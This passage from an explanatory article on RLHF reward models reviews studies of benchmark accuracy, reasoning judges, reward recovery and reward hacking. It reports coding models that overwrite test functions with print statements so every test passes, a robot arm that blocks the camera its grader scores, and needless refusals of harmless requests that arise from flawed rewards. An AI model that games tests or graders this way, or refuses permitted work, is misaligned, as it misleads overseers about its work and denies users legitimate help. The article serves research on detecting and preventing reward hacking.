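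| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

The reward model that was most accurate on UltraFeedback was the least accurate on the responses it would have to score, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. An even mixture lost little accuracy on either test. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

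A shift in prompts can be less harmful. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) cites studies in which a reward model for one language gave useful guidance in another.

Developers can also adapt a reward model to the policy's new responses without collecting new judgements. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the old comparisons after every few policy updates, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarization and chat, but it requires the starting model's probability for every response in the data, and weighting cannot add kinds of response that the data lack. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to unlabelled samples from the latest policy, which made training faster and improved the true reward. Like GAIL, both methods update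 the reward as the policy changes, but their labels still come from preferences.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

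The results were different in training, when Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Most of these reward models started from a model in the Tulu family, but three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different later training. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

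| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu, matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from Tulu, other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Before PPO, the language model scored 54.1. The three Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among its responses, yet training on them barely improved it. Among the nine matching reward models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO.

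Over-optimization may not be why the Llama-based models failed. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still have a good score in the table. These policies apparently never improved much. The effect of prompts is also hard to isolate, because the matching dataset included responses from the Tulu model, so the two datasets differed in responses as well as prompts.

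Razin and colleagues offer one possible explanation for slow improvement. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, while policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 1 and 0, but the second initially pushes the policy towards the better answer 100 times as hard. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed gain in true reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. V is zero in the extreme case of GAIL's discriminator after successful imitation.

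A test of this used a compressed version of the true reward, which ranked every pair correctly but barely separated typical responses. The policy improved much more slowly on this reward than on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. High reward variance therefore speeds up learning without making the reward more correct. In another test of four public reward models, the best one depended on which language model it trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

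### Judges that write out their reasons

Generative reward models are language models that compare two responses and write a verdict, often after some reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

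Lai and colleagues then checked whether the judges gave sound reasons for their correct verdicts. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a judge correctly picks the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy could score well with such a judge by using bullet points, even if its replies weren't kind.

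Training a judge on verdicts alone can make this worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on that benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the reference explanations also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if its verdict was correct and its reasons matched, that share fell to 29.2% and the policies trained with the judge did better. One weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided what matched them. A judge's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict.

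Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges of creative writing. Their gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. They trained smaller judges on its labels, using supervised learning for those that gave a verdict directly and reinforcement learning for those that reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the direct judges did. But when the judges compared fresh pairs of stories from a policy in training, the policy reached a higher peak gold rating with the direct judges in seven of eight matched settings.

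The sharpest contrast was among reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters. Training raised their accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained judge. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 300 points means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. Some reasoning judges taken from partway through training also produced better policies than the finished, more accurate versions.

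These results depend heavily on the gold judge. It gives direct verdicts and went through the same supervised training as the direct judges, so it may share some of their mistakes. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

A discriminator's high accuracy is just as easy to misread. Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to tell GPT-5.1's responses from a weaker model's, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. A random GPT-5.1 response outscored a random response from the weaker model 83.3% of the time for adult users and 91.0% for children. But when the discriminators chose among 16 responses from the weaker model, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Telling two models apart is a different task from ranking one model's responses, although the 16 responses may also have been too similar for the choice to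 matter much.

### Recovering a reward from a tuned model

The relearning test, which trains a new policy on a frozen reward, is stricter than any benchmark. Further tests of this kind come from attempts to recover the reward used to tune a language model with RLHF, in which the tuned model serves as the expert.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia models less toxic, then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic outputs well above toxic ones. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on its internal representations. The abstract reports up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. This figure comes from classifying sentences as toxic or non-toxic, where accuracy was 84.2% with the 70-million-parameter model and 88.5% with the 410-million-parameter one.

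That accuracy doesn't show that the method recovered the original reward. The training examples were already divided into toxic and non-toxic text, so an ordinary toxicity classifier could do well without learning anything about the tuned model. The extracted rewards were also slightly more accurate than the reward model used in RLHF. A faithful copy would have reproduced that model's mistakes, which someone investigating reward hacking needs to find.

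Reward ambiguity also appeared. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these classified text about equally well but scored it differently, some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The tuned model was trained on only one reward, so this variety mostly shows how hard it is to identify that reward from the model's outputs. The researchers instead see the variety as a strength, because it offers several interpretations of what people prefer.

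New policies trained on a good extracted reward did about as well as the original RLHF policies. With the smaller model, the chance of toxic output on one test was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after it, and 6.2% after training on the extracted reward. With the larger model, the corresponding figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so neither reward made much difference.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, started from the formula for the best policy under RLHF. Rearranging it gives

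r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

So if training reached the optimum, the differences between the tuned model and the starting model determine everything about the reward that matters for that policy. Learning about these differences doesn't require access to the models' probabilities. Beigi and colleagues trained a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contained four responses from the starting model. This network is similar to GAD's discriminator, with the tuned model as the teacher.

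Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on each of five known reward models, then tried to recover those reward models. The recovered rewards agreed with the originals on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. Because this agreement could hide differences where they matter most for training, the researchers also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, these policies beat the original tuned models 45.8% to 49.2% of the time. In a comparison of methods, the average true reward was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.55 for the original tuned model, and 4.41 for the new policy.

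This is a relearning test, and the recovered reward passed it. But the new policy started from the same model as the original and trained with the same settings, so it probably produced similar responses. A different model, or a much longer run, could produce responses not covered by the data used to recover the reward.

Beigi and colleagues then looked for the features behind reward hacking using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, each feature adds a separate amount to the score. They flagged any feature that raised the score on known hacked responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats.

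They then trained the tuned models further, subtracting the flagged features' contribution from the reward. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In a separate test of over-optimization, the subtraction raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38, while a stronger KL penalty raised it only to 3.78.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it is better at explaining a known fault than at finding an unknown one. It also attributes every change in the model's behaviour to the reward. This could mislead when a habit spreads to prompts where it was never rewarded, as the habit of mentioning goblins did in OpenAI's models. A reward recovered from those prompts would include a preference for goblins, although nothing had rewarded goblins there.

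### When nobody learned the reward

A serious objection to this comparison is that much reward hacking in current models involves no learned reward. A coding model, for example, may be rewarded for passing tests that a programmer wrote. If it finds a way to edit the tests, the fault has nothing to do with comparisons, coverage or a badly fitted network, so the theory of discriminators cannot explain it.

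Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, created this situation deliberately. They trained two small language models on programming problems, giving 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt told them to. At first, the models rewrote the tests in many responses but still failed, because the new tests checked answers that their code got wrong. They went back to trying to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, with little success, and then returned to rewriting the tests. This time they replaced the checks with print statements, so the tests always passed.

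The table compares models trained with and without this access. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the models could edit the tests, and problem-solving when the tests were locked.

| Model | Could edit tests in training? | Responses that hacked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

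Two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, hacked 79.0% and 75.2% of the time after training with access. Wu and Tang chose this setup because it makes hacking easy to identify, and they don't present it as typical of production systems.

One reply to the objection is that a reward's source matters less than its flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that human preferences, AI judgements and programmed checks all replace a complicated goal with a simpler score, and that optimization exploits the difference. The mathematics partly supports this, since the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π₀ · exp(r / β) / Z, is the same whether r is a neural network or a set of tests.

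Honest solutions and successful edits to the tests both earn 3.5 points, so under the formula, training leaves their relative odds on any one problem unchanged. This suggests that hacking should take over on problems where the starting model successfully edits the tests more often than it finds an honest solution. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time and successfully edits the tests 0.1% of the time, honest passes should remain 100 times as common as edits. If it solves a harder problem only once in a million attempts but still successfully edits the tests 0.1% of the time, edits should be 1,000 times as common as honest passes.

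Wu and Tang's experiments fit this pattern. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did return to it. Hacking took over sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each update. Hacking may have become almost universal because what a neural network learns on hard problems can affect how it handles easy ones, whereas the formula treats each problem separately.

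The experiment also shows that a change in dynamics can turn a good reward into a terrible one. The tests worked well as a reward only when the models could not edit them. AIRL was designed to handle changes in dynamics, but it learns a reward from demonstrations, which does not help when the policy can overwrite the test file.

Other remedies for learned rewards don't work here either. More comparisons would not help, and an ensemble of five editable tests would fail if the model could edit all five. Removing the model's permission to edit the tests is the obvious fix, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is generally simpler than their own method. Their method lowers the reward for responses whose internal activity resembles taking a shortcut, and it cut hacking to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. Having another language model penalize apparent hacking cut it to 31.6% and 23.6%,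 respectively. Such a judge reintroduces a learned component, which the policy may learn to fool.

Learned graders can be tampered with too, not just hand-written ones. Xu and Denil's robot arm, for example, blocked the camera whose images a frozen neural network was scoring. The network gave the obstructed image a high score because of how it had been trained, but the arm could exploit that error only because it could reach the space in front of the camera.
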